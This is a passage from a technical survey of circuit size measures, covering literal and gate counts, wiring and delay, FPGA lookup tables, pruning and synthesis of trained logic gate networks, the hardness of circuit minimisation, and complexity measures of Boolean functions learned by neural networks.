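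The 2023 experiment by Tempia Calvino, Mishchenko and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the size measure. They first ran ABC's high-effort node-minimising script twice on each of 22 designs. Two more runs of the same script then reduced nodes, literals and mapped area by only 0.6% each. From the same starting point, two runs of a script with the same sequence of commands, each modified to minimise literals, reduced nodes by 1.6%, literals by 2.3% and area by 2.8% on average. Control logic benefited more than arithmetic, and the largest reduction in area was 7%.

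Minimising nodes can therefore miss possible reductions in area, as Tempia Calvino and colleagues show. In one example, an optimiser deletes two nodes and adds one. The new node takes its inputs from two existing nodes that each fed only one place before. Both must now be separate signals, so G falls by one but M falls by three, and the number of literals rises by one. In another example, part of a multiplier, a change reduced the literals from 15 to 14 while the number of nodes stayed the same, and the area after mapping was 17% smaller.

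The literal-based script removed more nodes than the node-based script did, but part of its success may come from trying a new kind of move after the old kind had run out. A comparison across the designs avoids this problem because it uses only the baseline circuits. Among the 22 designs, the highest area per literal is 27% above the lowest, while the highest area per node is 60% above the lowest, so literal count is again the better predictor of area.

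Node count is good enough for rough comparisons. *Approximate Logic Synthesis* (2019) lists the node count and mapped area of 15 benchmark circuits, the smallest with 19 nodes and the largest with almost 58,000. Area per node stays between 2.1 and 2.7 units for all of them. Choosing between two versions of the same circuit is harder, even with literal counts. In one of the 22 designs from 2023, the literal-based script reduced literals by 1.6%, but the area rose by 0.7%.

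### Predicting gates from prime implicants

A literal count measures a circuit that someone has already factored. In the 1990s, Nemani and Najm tried to predict the number of gates before synthesis, from the Boolean function alone, in *High-Level Area and Power Estimation for VLSI Circuits*. They point out that earlier methods, which counted the ANDs and ORs in a sum of products, gave numbers that were much too high because synthesis usually finds a far smaller circuit. Nemani and Najm used the lengths of the products instead.

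Their method starts with a minimal sum of products for the function and another for its negation. Every row of the truth table is covered by at least one product from one of the two expressions. The method assigns each row the number of literals in the longest product that covers it, and L is the average over all rows. In practice they leave out products with a single literal, because these distort the estimate. For f, every product in ac + ad + bc + bd and in a′b′ + c′d′ has two literals, so L is 2. L is lower when the 1s and 0s of the function form large blocks in the truth table than when they are scattered.

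L can differ greatly from raw size. For the 20-input function (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄) ⋯ (x₁₉ + x₂₀), the minimal sum of products has 10,240 literals, but the function's L is about 2.45. L is this small because the function is 0 in 94% of the rows of its truth table, and products of two literals cover all of those rows. L is also the same for a function and its negation, since it takes both into account.

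To estimate gate count from L, Nemani and Najm generated random functions with up to 12 inputs, synthesised them, and plotted the number of gates against L. The gate count roughly doubled each time L rose by one. They drew a separate curve for each level of output entropy, which depends on the share of 1s in the truth table. Functions from real chips fell on or near the same curves. For circuits with several outputs, they added inputs that select one of up to 16 outputs, which turned the circuit into a single function. This took some account of logic shared between outputs. They then subtracted the estimated number of gates needed for the selection.

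On 37 benchmark circuits the average error was 21.65%, with individual errors ranging from about 3% to 56%. Nemani and Najm's earlier version for single outputs, described in *High-Level Power Estimation and the Area Complexity of Boolean Functions*, was based on a similar average and sometimes did much worse, predicting 525 gates for one function that needed 129. Errors of this size are acceptable for an early budget but too large for choosing between similar circuits. Still, the lengths of the products carry information about cost that their number does not.

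The method fails on parity. Every product in the minimal expressions for parity and its negation contains all n inputs, so L equals n. The prediction doubles with each extra input, while the smallest AND/OR circuit grows by only three gates. Nemani and Najm excluded circuits with large arrays of XOR gates for this reason. They suggest that their measure doesn't capture the extreme regularity of such functions.

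### Wires and speed

A chip also needs room for the wires between its gates. Pedram, Bhat and Kuh, in *Combining Technology Mapping with Layout*, cite studies from the 1980s in which wires took up more than half of the chip. Their own results for 14 benchmark circuits suggest that wires take up a larger share of the area in larger circuits. With a conventional mapper, gates occupied 45% of the area in the smallest circuit (43 literals) and 21% in the largest (1,763 literals). Multiplying a large circuit's literal count by the area per literal of a small circuit will therefore underestimate the large circuit's area.

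Pedram and colleagues then compared this mapper with one that accounted for the positions of the gates. A conventional mapper may choose one four-input gate because it is smaller than two gates with fewer inputs. If the four signals come from distant parts of the chip, two gates placed near the signals' sources can save more wiring area than they add in gate area. On average, the new mapper reduced chip area by 7% and delay by 9%. In the most striking case, both mappers started from the same network of 552 literals. The new one used 8% more gate area, but its finished chip was 21% smaller.

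Those proportions are specific to the manufacturing technology of the time. But the problem remains, and *Physically Aware Synthesis Revisited* (2024) still uses gate placement to guide the choice of cells.

Wiring can also change which of two circuits is smaller. In *Does gate count matter?*, Raghuraman and Nazhandali (2019) compared three versions of the S-box, the part of the AES cipher that replaces each byte with another. One came from a tool that minimises the number of gates, one from an algebraic simplification by Canright, and one from a plain table of the function. At minimum area, the low-gate version was 20% smaller than Canright's after synthesis but 20% bigger after placement and routing. It was 50% smaller than the table version after synthesis and still 40% smaller after placement and routing.

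At high speed, the low-gate S-box was already 40% larger than the table version and 25% larger than Canright's before routing. It consisted mostly of XORs, and an XOR cell is 2 to 2.5 times as large as other cells. It also had little room for shortening. Synthesis took it from 17 levels of gates to 18 but cut the table version from 33 to 14, so the table version could meet the same deadline with fewer and smaller cells on its longest path. Raghuraman and Nazhandali conclude that gate count predicts area well at low speed but has no correlation with hardware quality at high speed. The second claim is a little stronger than their results, in which the gate count of the S-boxes still correlated moderately with area at high speed.

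The number of levels doesn't predict delay very well either. *ML-based AIG Timing Prediction to Enhance Logic Optimization* (Jiang, Yan and Sapatnekar, 2024) reports a correlation of only 0.74 between levels and delay after mapping, across many and-inverter graphs generated for one multiplier. Two graphs for one circuit each had 178 nodes and 14 levels, and their areas differed by just 4%, but one had a delay of 1.75 nanoseconds and the other 1.33. Delays differ partly because the mapper merges several nodes into a single cell, which shortens some paths more than others, and partly because a gate becomes slower as it drives more gates. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on features that reflect these effects, and it predicted delay with an average error of about 4%.

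Energy use has to be measured separately. At minimum area, the low-gate S-box was half the size of the table version but used only 15% to 20% less power, and at high speed it used more. In some low-power designs, however, the number of literals matters directly. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a synthesis method for adiabatic logic, a style of circuit that saves energy by recovering some of the charge it uses. It defines a circuit's cost as the number of transistor inputs that have to be charged, which is the number of literal occurrences. This number can differ between two circuits with the same number of gates.

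### Lookup tables

An FPGA stores an expression's truth table instead of building gates to fit the expression, so the transistor argument no longer applies. A six-input lookup table holds 64 bits, one for each combination of inputs, and uses the inputs to select the right bit. *HeuriGym* (2025) states that any part of a network with at most K inputs can therefore be mapped to one K-input table, so the number of tables measures the area.

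Six-input AND has six literals. Six-input parity has 192 when written as a sum of products and 40 when built up by repeated halving, and any formula of ANDs and ORs for it needs at least 36. On this device, both functions take exactly one six-input table, and the two tables differ only in the bits they hold. Seven-input AND has seven literals, so by literal count it should need far less hardware than six-input parity, but it needs two tables because each table has only six inputs.

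AND and parity also need the same number of tables as each other for larger numbers of inputs. Each six-input table can merge six signals into one, so n inputs need at least (n − 1)/5 tables, rounded up. A tree of tables reaches this minimum for both functions. With 16 inputs, each function takes three tables, although parity needs 256 literals and AND needs 16.

For the two-bit multiplier, the nine-gate circuit that Elser and Lal's network learned and the certified eight-gate minimum also need the same number of tables. Each of the four outputs depends on at most four inputs, so four tables are enough, and four are necessary because each table produces only one output.

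The University of Washington notes state the assumption that reducing literals will also be good for FPGAs. Tests by Mishchenko and colleagues give this little support. On large benchmarks that an industrial tool had already optimised, literal-based optimisation with MVSIS reduced neither area nor delay after mapping to lookup tables, while ABC's node-based method reduced both. The doubt about the algorithms in the standard-cell comparison applies here too. For an FPGA, it is best to run the mapper and count the lookup tables.

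Other technologies change the ranking in other ways. *AnySyn* (Wang, Lee and De Micheli, 2023) compares three equivalent networks. As and-inverter graphs, two have four nodes and one has nine. In quantum circuits and some cryptographic applications, XOR takes so many fewer resources than AND that designers count only the ANDs. By that count, the nine-node network has the lowest cost, with three ANDs against four in each of the others.

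### From designed circuits to learned ones

These studies tested benchmark circuits designed by people, including processors, memory controllers, encryption hardware and bus interfaces. The argument from transistors also applies to learned circuits, because each literal in a Boolean expression obtained from a trained network still takes about two transistors in static CMOS. The measured relationships are less certain to hold for learned circuits, because they depend on what the tested circuits have in common. For example, a learned circuit with many XORs could have a much larger area than expected from its gate count, and Nemani and Najm's method could badly overestimate its number of gates.

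Nemani and Najm give an example of such a transfer failing badly. An earlier model, which other researchers had fitted to random functions, assumed that cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It predicted about 400 million gates for a 32-input circuit that needs 84. Random functions did give useful predictions once Nemani and Najm replaced the number of inputs with L, but they could only establish this by synthesising real chip circuits and comparing the results. Learned circuits need the same check, which requires synthesising trained networks.

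## How much of a trained logic network's size survives simplification?

On small image-recognition tasks, simple pruning removes roughly half of the neurons in a trained logic network without changing any of its outputs. Synthesis for a particular chip then simplifies what remains, shrinking some kinds of network much more than others. A network with fewer neurons than another can therefore need more hardware.

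### Training a network of gates

During training, each neuron in a differentiable logic gate network outputs a weighted mixture of the 16 two-input functions. The weights come from 16 trainable numbers, z₁ to z₁₆, which a *softmax* makes positive and scales so that they sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₆))

Each function in the mixture is a formula for the probability that the gate outputs 1 when its inputs are independently 1 with probabilities a and b. For OR this is a + b − ab, and for XOR it is a + b − 2ab. Gradient descent shifts weight towards the functions that reduce the network's error.

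By the end of training, most neurons have converged on one function. *Discretisation* keeps only each neuron's highest-weighted function, so it changes little. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, it changed accuracy by less than 0.1% on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits.

In this original method, training determines each neuron's function but not its wiring. Each neuron takes two inputs from the previous layer, picked at random before training starts. The last layer has an equal-sized group of neurons for each class, and the network outputs the class whose group has the most 1s.

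### Copies, constants and duplicates

Copies are useful in a network with fixed layers because a signal computed in layer 1 and used in layer 4 has to cross layers 2 and 3, and a neuron can only pass it on unchanged by copying it. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* counts the functions in a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Copies and negations were common in the two middle layers. The first layer had more ANDs, ORs and their negations, and the last had mostly XORs and their negations. Constants were rare, and the last layer had none.

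Later networks have another source of copies. With equal weights on all 16 functions, a neuron outputs 0.5 for any input, because the functions form eight pairs of opposites. The usual random initialisation starts neurons close to this state, so a deep stack of them passes on little information and very small gradients. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) instead start every neuron with about 90% of its weight on copying one input. Training replaces the copy with a real operation where that helps. This initialisation allowed them to train networks with more than six layers. The leftover copies need only a wire in hardware, but each adds as much to a neuron count as an XOR does.

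Duplicates are sometimes unavoidable. A convolutional network applies the same small piece of logic, called a *kernel*, at every position in an image. The medium MNIST network in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, by Wang and colleagues, has 256 kernels in its first layer, each a single function of two pixels in a 3 × 3 window. The window contains 36 pairs of pixels. Of the 16 possible functions of a pair, ten depend on both pixels, or five if a function and its negation count as one. On that count, at most 180 kernels can be different gates, and at least 76 must be constants, copies or negations of a single pixel, or repeats of other kernels. Each kernel appears at 196 positions, so the layer has almost 15,000 redundant neurons. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) treats such redundancy as an obstacle to building larger networks.

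Some copies are hard to detect because they depend on how the input images are encoded. A CIFAR-10 network may receive the brightness of a colour as three bits: "at least 0.25", "at least 0.5" and "at least 0.75". A value that reaches 0.75 also reaches 0.25, so an AND of those two bits is a copy of the "at least 0.75" bit. Software that simplifies the gates without information about this encoding has to keep the AND, because it would not be a copy if the bits were independent.

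### From neurons to an FPGA circuit

Wang and colleagues report three sizes for each network, which show how much each stage removes. Their training method also learns the wiring. Each neuron chooses among 16 combinations of a function and two inputs, and training keeps replacing combinations that aren't useful. For comparison, they trained versions of TreeLogicNet, Petersen and colleagues' convolutional design, whose kernels are small trees of gates. They applied the same pruning and synthesis to both designs.

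The pruning algorithm works backwards from the outputs and discards every neuron it does not reach. It replaces copies with wires, folds negations into the gates they feed, and connects all constants to one shared source. Each remaining neuron counts as one operation. The algorithm is deliberately simpler than logic synthesis. As written, it does not merge duplicates, and it still counts an AND with a constant 1 input as an operation.

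Vivado, the synthesis program for Xilinx FPGAs, then simplifies the logic further and maps it to the chip. Wang and colleagues give the size of the result in megabytes rather than lookup tables, so the ratios between networks are more informative than the values. In the table, "Compact" refers to their networks. The last column divides circuit size by the number of operations.

| Data | Network | Accuracy | Neurons | Operations after pruning | FPGA circuit (MB) | Bytes per operation |
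|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | TreeLogicNet S | 97.77% | 185,000 | 117,000 | 11.2 | 96 |
| MNIST | Compact S | 99.31% | 260,000 | 130,000 | 32.4 | 249 |
| MNIST | Compact M | 99.38% | 520,000 | 251,000 | 63.6 | 253 |
| MNIST | TreeLogicNet M | 98.96% | 740,000 | 427,000 | 34.6 | 81 |
| MNIST | TreeLogicNet L | 99.33% | 11.8 million | 6.20 million | 484.6 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Compact T | 62.71% | 145,000 | 85,200 | 19.7 | 231 |
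| CIFAR-10 | Compact S | 67.12% | 291,000 | 163,000 | 38.3 | 235 |
| CIFAR-10 | Compact M | 70.22% | 582,000 | 319,000 | 76.4 | 240 |
| CIFAR-10 | TreeLogicNet S | 59.79% | 874,000 | 521,000 | 49.3 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Compact L | 72.56% | 2.33 million | 1.08 million | 266.9 | 247 |
| CIFAR-10 | TreeLogicNet M | 71.37% | 7.00 million | 3.66 million | 337.5 | 92 |

Between 46% and 63% of the neurons remain after pruning. This share varies so little that ranking the networks by neuron count or by operation count gives the same order on both datasets. Ranking them by circuit size gives mostly the same order, but one pair is reversed on each dataset. On MNIST, Compact M has 41% fewer operations than TreeLogicNet M, but its circuit is 84% larger. On CIFAR-10, Compact M has 39% fewer operations than TreeLogicNet S, but its circuit is 55% larger.

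Within either design, the number of operations predicts circuit size quite well. But an operation in a Compact network takes up about two and a half to three times as much of the FPGA circuit as one in a TreeLogicNet, probably because each gate in a tree feeds only one other gate, so a lookup table can absorb several of them. A tree with eight inputs, for example, has seven gates but fits into two six-input tables. In a Compact network, many signals feed several neurons, and each of these signals usually needs its own table.

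The Compact networks' size advantage therefore shrinks during synthesis. On MNIST, Compact S comes within 0.02 percentage points of the accuracy of TreeLogicNet L with 47 times fewer operations, and its circuit is still 15 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, Compact L is more accurate than TreeLogicNet M with 3.4 times fewer operations, but its circuit is only 1.3 times smaller. Smaller circuits were not always faster, since every Compact network ran faster than every TreeLogicNet on the same dataset, including the TreeLogicNets with smaller circuits.

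A reduction in gates can also disappear completely at the last stage, when the circuit is mapped to devices. *RENESIS* gives an example from circuit design, a six-gate circuit with a duplicated AND and a double negation. Removing these redundancies leaves three gates, but both versions need 12 devices because the mapper absorbs the redundancy.

### Counting the votes

Neuron counts leave out the circuitry that counts the 1s in each class's group. Each full adder turns three signals into two, so counting takes about one full adder for every neuron in the last layer. The standard medium-sized MNIST network has six layers of 64,000 neurons each. At seven AND and OR gates per full adder, its counters need about 450,000 gates, more than the network's 384,000 neurons.

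In a 2026 University of Florida study, *Resource Utilization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks Deployed on FPGAs*, Wormald, Kravatsky and colleagues synthesised 390 networks of different depths and widths, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. The number of lookup tables correlated at 0.80 with the width of the last layer, 0.72 with the total number of gates and 0.36 with the number of layers.

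Adding a final layer half as wide as the others reduced the number of lookup tables by 28% on average, although the effect varied considerably between networks. Average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The modified networks had more neurons but needed fewer tables because they had fewer outputs to count.

Delay, measured in clock cycles, also depended on the last layer, correlating at 0.76 with that layer's width and only 0.24 with the network's depth. Power differed by less than two watts between the most and least demanding designs, so Wormald and colleagues suggest that engineers can usually ignore it when choosing between networks of this kind. Only 31% of the designs completed the full hardware build, mostly because the routing software could not fit the wires. The power figures come from these completed builds, while the table counts are estimates from synthesis. In the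 completed builds, the final table count was proportional to the estimate.

### Trading accuracy for size

Pruning and synthesis preserve what the network computes, but engineers can get smaller circuits if they accept some errors. *Two-Stage Unit Tying for Simplifying Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, published in 2026, does this by forcing selected gates to output a constant. If a gate always outputs 0, any AND that reads it also becomes 0, and any OR or XOR that reads it becomes a copy of its other input. The gates that fed the tied gate may also become unnecessary, so tying one gate can remove many others.

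The hard part is choosing which gates to tie. In an ordinary neural network, one can remove weights close to zero and expect little change. A gate has no such weights, and tying it can flip its output on a large share of inputs. Two ties that are harmless separately can cause errors together. The method first uses a fast approximation to select more candidates than it needs, then refines the selection by measuring the effect of actual changes. It reduced the number of lookup tables after synthesis by up to 48% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on MNIST, with a modest loss of accuracy. These percentages do not measure the redundancy in the original circuits, because the smaller circuits compute different functions.

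Training can also favour smaller gates. In *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, Fieldhouse and Tang (2026) penalise each neuron's expected area on a conventional chip. In their cell library, a constant or an inverter occupies 5.7 square micrometres, an AND 9.5 and an XOR 15.2. The penalty reduced the area of an MNIST network by 35% without changing the number of neurons, and accuracy fell from 98.04% to 97.66%. Petersen and colleagues state that gate counts are proportional to chip area, but this can only hold when the mix of gates stays the same.

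The mix of gates changed a great deal in the smaller network, where the average neuron occupies 6.1 square micrometres. Every cell other than a constant or an inverter occupies at least 7.6, so at least 79% of the neurons must be constants or inverters. Fieldhouse and Tang give each neuron its own cell without simplifying the network first. Pruning would remove most of these neurons, so the reported area is probably far larger than necessary.

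### Extracting logic from ordinary networks

Before researchers could train networks of gates directly, they extracted logic from ordinary neural networks. NullaNet, which Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram introduced in 2018, trained networks whose neurons output 0 or 1 and then turned each neuron into a truth table. For neurons with many inputs, it filled in only the rows that occurred in the training data. According to *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, the method in *Making Logic Learnable with Neural Networks* (2020) translated a trained network into a collection of decision trees, and the trees into an and-inverter graph. Its developers tested it on two medical datasets and argued that doctors could inspect and verify small logical networks.

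*New Stories on the Structural Bias in Logic Synthesis*, a 2024 workshop paper by Fišer and Schmidt, examines problems caused by partly filled truth tables. Fišer and Schmidt converted an MNIST network whose layers each had 100 binary inputs and 100 binary outputs. A truth table for such a layer has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. They specified 60,000 of these rows, the number of training images in MNIST. The remaining rows were *don't-cares*, so the circuit could output either value there.

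Their plan was standard: minimise the sum of products with Espresso, then pass the result to the synthesis program ABC. Espresso can minimise several outputs together so that they share products. With all 100 outputs it ran for an extremely long time and crashed. With groups of 25 it finished after several days. They then tried smaller groups, down to one output at a time, expecting worse circuits because fewer outputs could share products. For two layers combined, the results were:

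| Outputs minimised together | Products from Espresso | Two-input gates from ABC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,309 | 57,708 |
| 5 | 16,932 | 75,290 |
| 10 | 16,270 | 92,895 |
| 25 | 15,129 | 140,360 |

The smallest sum of products led to the largest circuit. Going from single outputs to groups of 25 reduced the number of products by 13% but multiplied the number of gates by 2.4. This is direct evidence from a trained network that reducing one measure of syntactic size can greatly increase another.

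Don't-cares are the main cause. Espresso fills in unspecified rows in whatever way lets several outputs share a product. ABC then receives a complete function and cannot change those choices, even if others would have allowed better factoring. Fišer and Schmidt suspect that the shared products are poorly suited to multi-level circuits, but they have no full explanation. They found the same pattern with random functions, and two commercial synthesis programs gave similar results. The harm was much smaller with nearly complete truth tables.

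The four circuits in the table may compute four different functions. They give the same outputs on the 60,000 specified rows, but on any other row their outputs can differ from each other and from the original network's.

### How the size depends on the data

The smallest expression for the running example f = (a + b)(c + d) shrinks when some rows are unspecified, and it grows back as the data fill them in. Suppose the data contain four inputs, written in the order abcd: 0000, 1000 and 0010, where f is 0, and 1010, where f is 1. The smallest expression that fits is ac, which has two literals and is wrong in five of the 16 rows of f. If the data also include 0110, where f is 1, the smallest expression becomes c(a + b), which has three literals and is wrong in three rows. Adding 1001, where f is also 1, brings the data to six rows and makes all four variables necessary, so (a + b)(c + d) is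 then a smallest expression.

Adding data can never reduce the minimum circuit size, because any circuit that fits the larger dataset also fits the smaller one. The smallest circuit that fits a sample is therefore no larger than the smallest circuit for the full function, and may be much smaller. A researcher who extracts logic from 10,000 images may report a smaller circuit than one who uses 60,000, even for the same network. Measured sizes may not always grow with the dataset, however, because heuristics may miss the minimum by different amounts.

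The reason a row has no specified output also matters. Some of these don't-care rows can never occur. For example, the bits "at least 0.75" and "at least 0.25" cannot be 1 and 0 for the same colour value, so a simplifier can choose any output for that combination without changing the network's behaviour on any image it can receive. Other rows are possible but absent from the data. If a new image produces one of them, the extracted circuit may give a different answer from the network.

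### Why reported sizes are upper bounds

The size of the circuit that a synthesis program finds is only an upper bound on the minimum size. Finding the minimum is *NP-hard* in several versions of the problem, which means that a fast algorithm for it could also be used to quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. One of these is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any setting of the inputs makes a logical expression equal 1.

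Minimising a given circuit is at least as hard as deciding whether a circuit is satisfiable. Suppose the output of any circuit F is ANDed with two new inputs, y and z. If F can never equal 1, the new function is constantly 0 and needs no gates. Otherwise it depends on both y and z, so it needs at least one gate. A program that always found the minimum could therefore be used to decide whether F is satisfiable. The argument also works for factored forms.

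That proof does not work for sums of products, because their satisfiability is easy to check: any product without a contradiction can equal 1. Masek gave a different proof in 1979 that finding the smallest sum of products is NP-hard even from a complete truth table. In 1998 Umans showed that the problem is probably harder still when the function is given as a sum of products, because one has to find a small expression and also check that it agrees with the original on every input, which is hard too. Buchfuhrer and Umans later extended this result to factored forms.

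Nobody has proved that finding the smallest circuit for a complete truth table is NP-hard, or found a fast algorithm for it. Hirahara proved in 2022, using a randomized reduction, that the problem is NP-hard when the table has don't-cares. Researchers face this version when they extract a circuit from data.

There is now a similar result for counting neurons instead of gates. Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, considers neurons that output a weighted sum of their inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative. Given a target function and an error tolerance, the problem is to find the fewest neurons in two hidden layers that approximate the target closely enough. The proof turns a logical expression into a target function:

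1. The binary digits of the first input list a truth value for each variable in the expression.
2. The target equals 1 on a small region around each number that encodes a satisfying assignment. If there are none, it is 0 everywhere except for a faint bump elsewhere, which only ensures that the target is never completely zero.
3. If the expression is unsatisfiable, the bump is small enough to ignore, so a network that always outputs 0 meets the tolerance with no hidden neurons.
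4. If the expression is satisfiable, always outputting 0 gives too large an error. Any two-hidden-layer network that meets the tolerance then needs at least d + 2 neurons, where d is the number of inputs.

The expression's satisfiability can therefore be determined from the minimum number of neurons. Lee proves this for every fixed number of inputs and outputs. But the targets are artificial, and the tolerance halves with each additional variable in the expression. If NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, the result rules out a fast method that works for every target. It does not show that networks trained on real data are hard to minimise.

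Even so, no one can currently prove a useful lower bound for a real network. The strongest lower bounds proved for explicitly defined functions are only about five ANDs and ORs per input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a bound of that strength would be below 4,000 gates, while the smallest Compact network for MNIST has 130,000 operations after pruning. The true minimum could be anywhere between those two numbers.

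The minimum for the *task* can be lower still, because many functions classify the images equally well. TreeLogicNet L and Compact S have almost the same accuracy on MNIST, but one has 45 times as many neurons as the other. A researcher who knew only the larger network might conclude that the task needs millions of gates. *LILogic Net* (2025) describes another attempt to make networks smaller, by learning the connections as well as the gates.

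### Certifying a minimum with a SAT solver

For small functions, a SAT solver can find the minimum number of gates and prove that no smaller number is enough, as Elser and Lal did for the two-bit multiplier. This method, called *exact synthesis*, uses a logical formula that, for a given number of gates r, is satisfiable exactly when some circuit with r gates matches every row of the truth table.

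If the formula is satisfiable, the solver's solution describes a working circuit with r gates. If it is unsatisfiable, no circuit with r or fewer gates exists, because adding useless gates to a smaller circuit would produce one with r gates. Proving that r is the minimum therefore requires showing that the formula is satisfiable for r gates and unsatisfiable for r − 1.

The unsatisfiable answer is usually harder to obtain because the solver has to rule out every possible circuit. Even before counting the choice of operation for each gate, there are about 860 million ways to choose the two signals that each gate reads for seven gates on four inputs, and about 6 × 10²⁰ for 12 gates on six inputs. A solver can rule out many of these at once, but the search still grows extremely quickly, and each additional input doubles the number of rows. If the solver runs out of time at r − 1 gates, the r-gate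 circuit remains an upper bound.

Leaving out the don't-care rows makes the formula smaller. The certificate then applies to all circuits that agree with the network on the specified rows, but it does not show that the network's full function has a circuit that small.

### Comparing two learned circuits fairly

Minimum sizes are infeasible to compute for networks of practical size, so a comparison between two networks has to rely on upper bounds. The comparison is fair only if the same method produced both bounds, because the choice of method can change the result by more than the difference between the networks.

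A single setting can greatly change a network's reported size. *BitLogic* (2026), a framework for training networks for FPGAs, reports the size of one design in gate equivalents, the total cell area divided by the area of a two-input NAND. The design needed 109,073 gate equivalents when optimized for maximum throughput, 63,616 for lowest latency and 40,004 for fewest resources. Two research groups using different settings could therefore report sizes that differ by a factor of 2.7 with no difference in training.

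A comparison of two learned circuits should therefore use the same tool, gate library, settings and target device for both. The optimisation effort should also match. Fišer and Schmidt ran their ABC script 20 times on each circuit, and a circuit that went through it only once would be at a disadvantage. The tool should treat don't-cares the same way for both circuits, and if the don't-cares come from data, both circuits should have the same set of specified inputs. Either both sizes or neither should include the counters at the output. If the circuits differ in accuracy, the comparison should report accuracy alongside size, as Wang and colleagues do.

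Simplifying two circuits with the same synthesis program can still favour one of them, because the result can depend on how each circuit's function is written in the input. It is useful to check the comparison with a second program. If the two programs produce different rankings, the comparison has not established which circuit is smaller.

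## Do the measures agree on functions that neural networks learn?

Comparing measures is much easier for a network with only a few inputs, because a computer can run the network on every possible combination of input values. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations. The 128 outputs form the complete truth table of the function the network computes, and researchers can calculate any complexity measure from that table without looking inside the network. Studies of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to compute simple functions, do this for thousands or millions of networks, some trained and others with random weights.

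In these experiments the measures mostly rise and fall together, but much of this agreement could come from t, the number of rows where the function is 1. Among functions with the same t, the measures can disagree sharply, and a function that needs few gates can be very hard to learn.

### Five measures of one truth table

Two of the common measures are sizes of expressions. One is the number of literals in the smallest sum of products, and the other is the number of ANDs and ORs in the shortest expression of any depth. The remaining three measures are computed directly from the output column of the truth table.

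*Entropy* measures how evenly the outputs are split between 0 and 1. If p = t/2ⁿ is the share of rows where the function is 1, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function that is 1 in exactly half of the rows.

*Sensitivity* measures how often flipping one input changes the output. A truth table for n inputs has n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs of rows that differ in a single input, and sensitivity is the share of these pairs with different outputs.

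*Lempel–Ziv complexity* measures how well the output column compresses when read as a string. One simple version counts the phrases produced by cutting the string from left to right, ending each phrase as soon as it no longer matches any earlier stretch of the string. The column for a four-input AND is fifteen 0s followed by a 1. It has two phrases, because the first 0 is one phrase and the other fourteen repeat it, so the second phrase doesn't end until the 1. The column for four-input parity has seven phrases: 0, 1, 10, 100, 1100, 1011 and a leftover 0.

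The table applies all five measures to four functions of four inputs, with the rows in counting order from 0000 to 1111.

| Function | t | SOP literals | ANDs and ORs in shortest expression | Lempel–Ziv phrases | Entropy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcd (AND) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.125 |
| a (single variable) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (a + b)(c + d) | 9 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.375 |
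| Parity | 8 | 32 | 15 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The two expression sizes rank the single variable as the simplest function. The other three measures rank AND as the simplest, because its output is almost always 0. Entropy assigns the same value to the single variable and parity.

Some numbers also depend on arbitrary choices. The length of the shortest expression depends on the gate library, and the Lempel–Ziv count depends on the order of the inputs. The function b has four phrases and a has three, although they differ only in the name of the variable. By the Lempel–Ziv count, parity also becomes simpler relative to the length of its column as the number of inputs grows. Each extra input doubles the length but adds only two phrases, at least up to six inputs, where the count is 11.

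### Measuring random networks

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared several of these measures on transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, and on LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one element at a time and keeps a running memory. The networks were small and had no pretraining, so the results are weak evidence about current language models.

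To compare the measures, they drew 200,000 networks with seven inputs, one to eight layers and random weights. They computed each network's truth table and used SymPy, an algebra program, to find the smallest sum of products, whose size here was the number of operators and operands. Finding the smallest sum was too slow for more than ten inputs. They also computed entropy, sensitivity and the *critical sample ratio*, the share of rows with at least one neighbour that has a different output.

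Sensitivity correlated significantly with each of the other measures. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that a highly sensitive function always has high entropy, but a function with high entropy need not be highly sensitive. The first claim follows from counting pairs of neighbours with different outputs. Each pair contains one row where the function is 1 and one where it is 0, and each row belongs to at most n pairs, so sensitivity cannot exceed twice the share of the rarer output. A function equal to a single input variable illustrates the second claim, since it has maximum entropy but low sensitivity. Its critical sample ratio is also at the maximum, because every row has exactly one neighbour with a different output.

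Sensitivity should agree with SOP size for a similar reason. Suppose every product in a sum of products has at most w literals. In any row where the function is 1, some product equals 1, and flipping an input outside that product leaves the output at 1, so at most w inputs can change the output of that row. A function that is 1 in half of the rows and has sensitivity S therefore needs at least one product with S · n or more literals. For parity, S is 1, so at least one product needs n literals.

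The argument depends on a sum of products having only two levels, one of ANDs and one OR. Bhattamishra and colleagues mention a more general result, that circuits of ANDs and ORs with a fixed number of levels can compute only functions with low average sensitivity if their size grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of inputs, n. This limit doesn't apply to deeper circuits, which is why parity can have the highest possible sensitivity and still need only 3(n − 1) gates.

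### How the number of true rows creates a correlation

Random networks differ greatly in t. *Neural Networks are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) considers a single neuron that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is above 0. It proves that if positive and negative weights are equally likely, t is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

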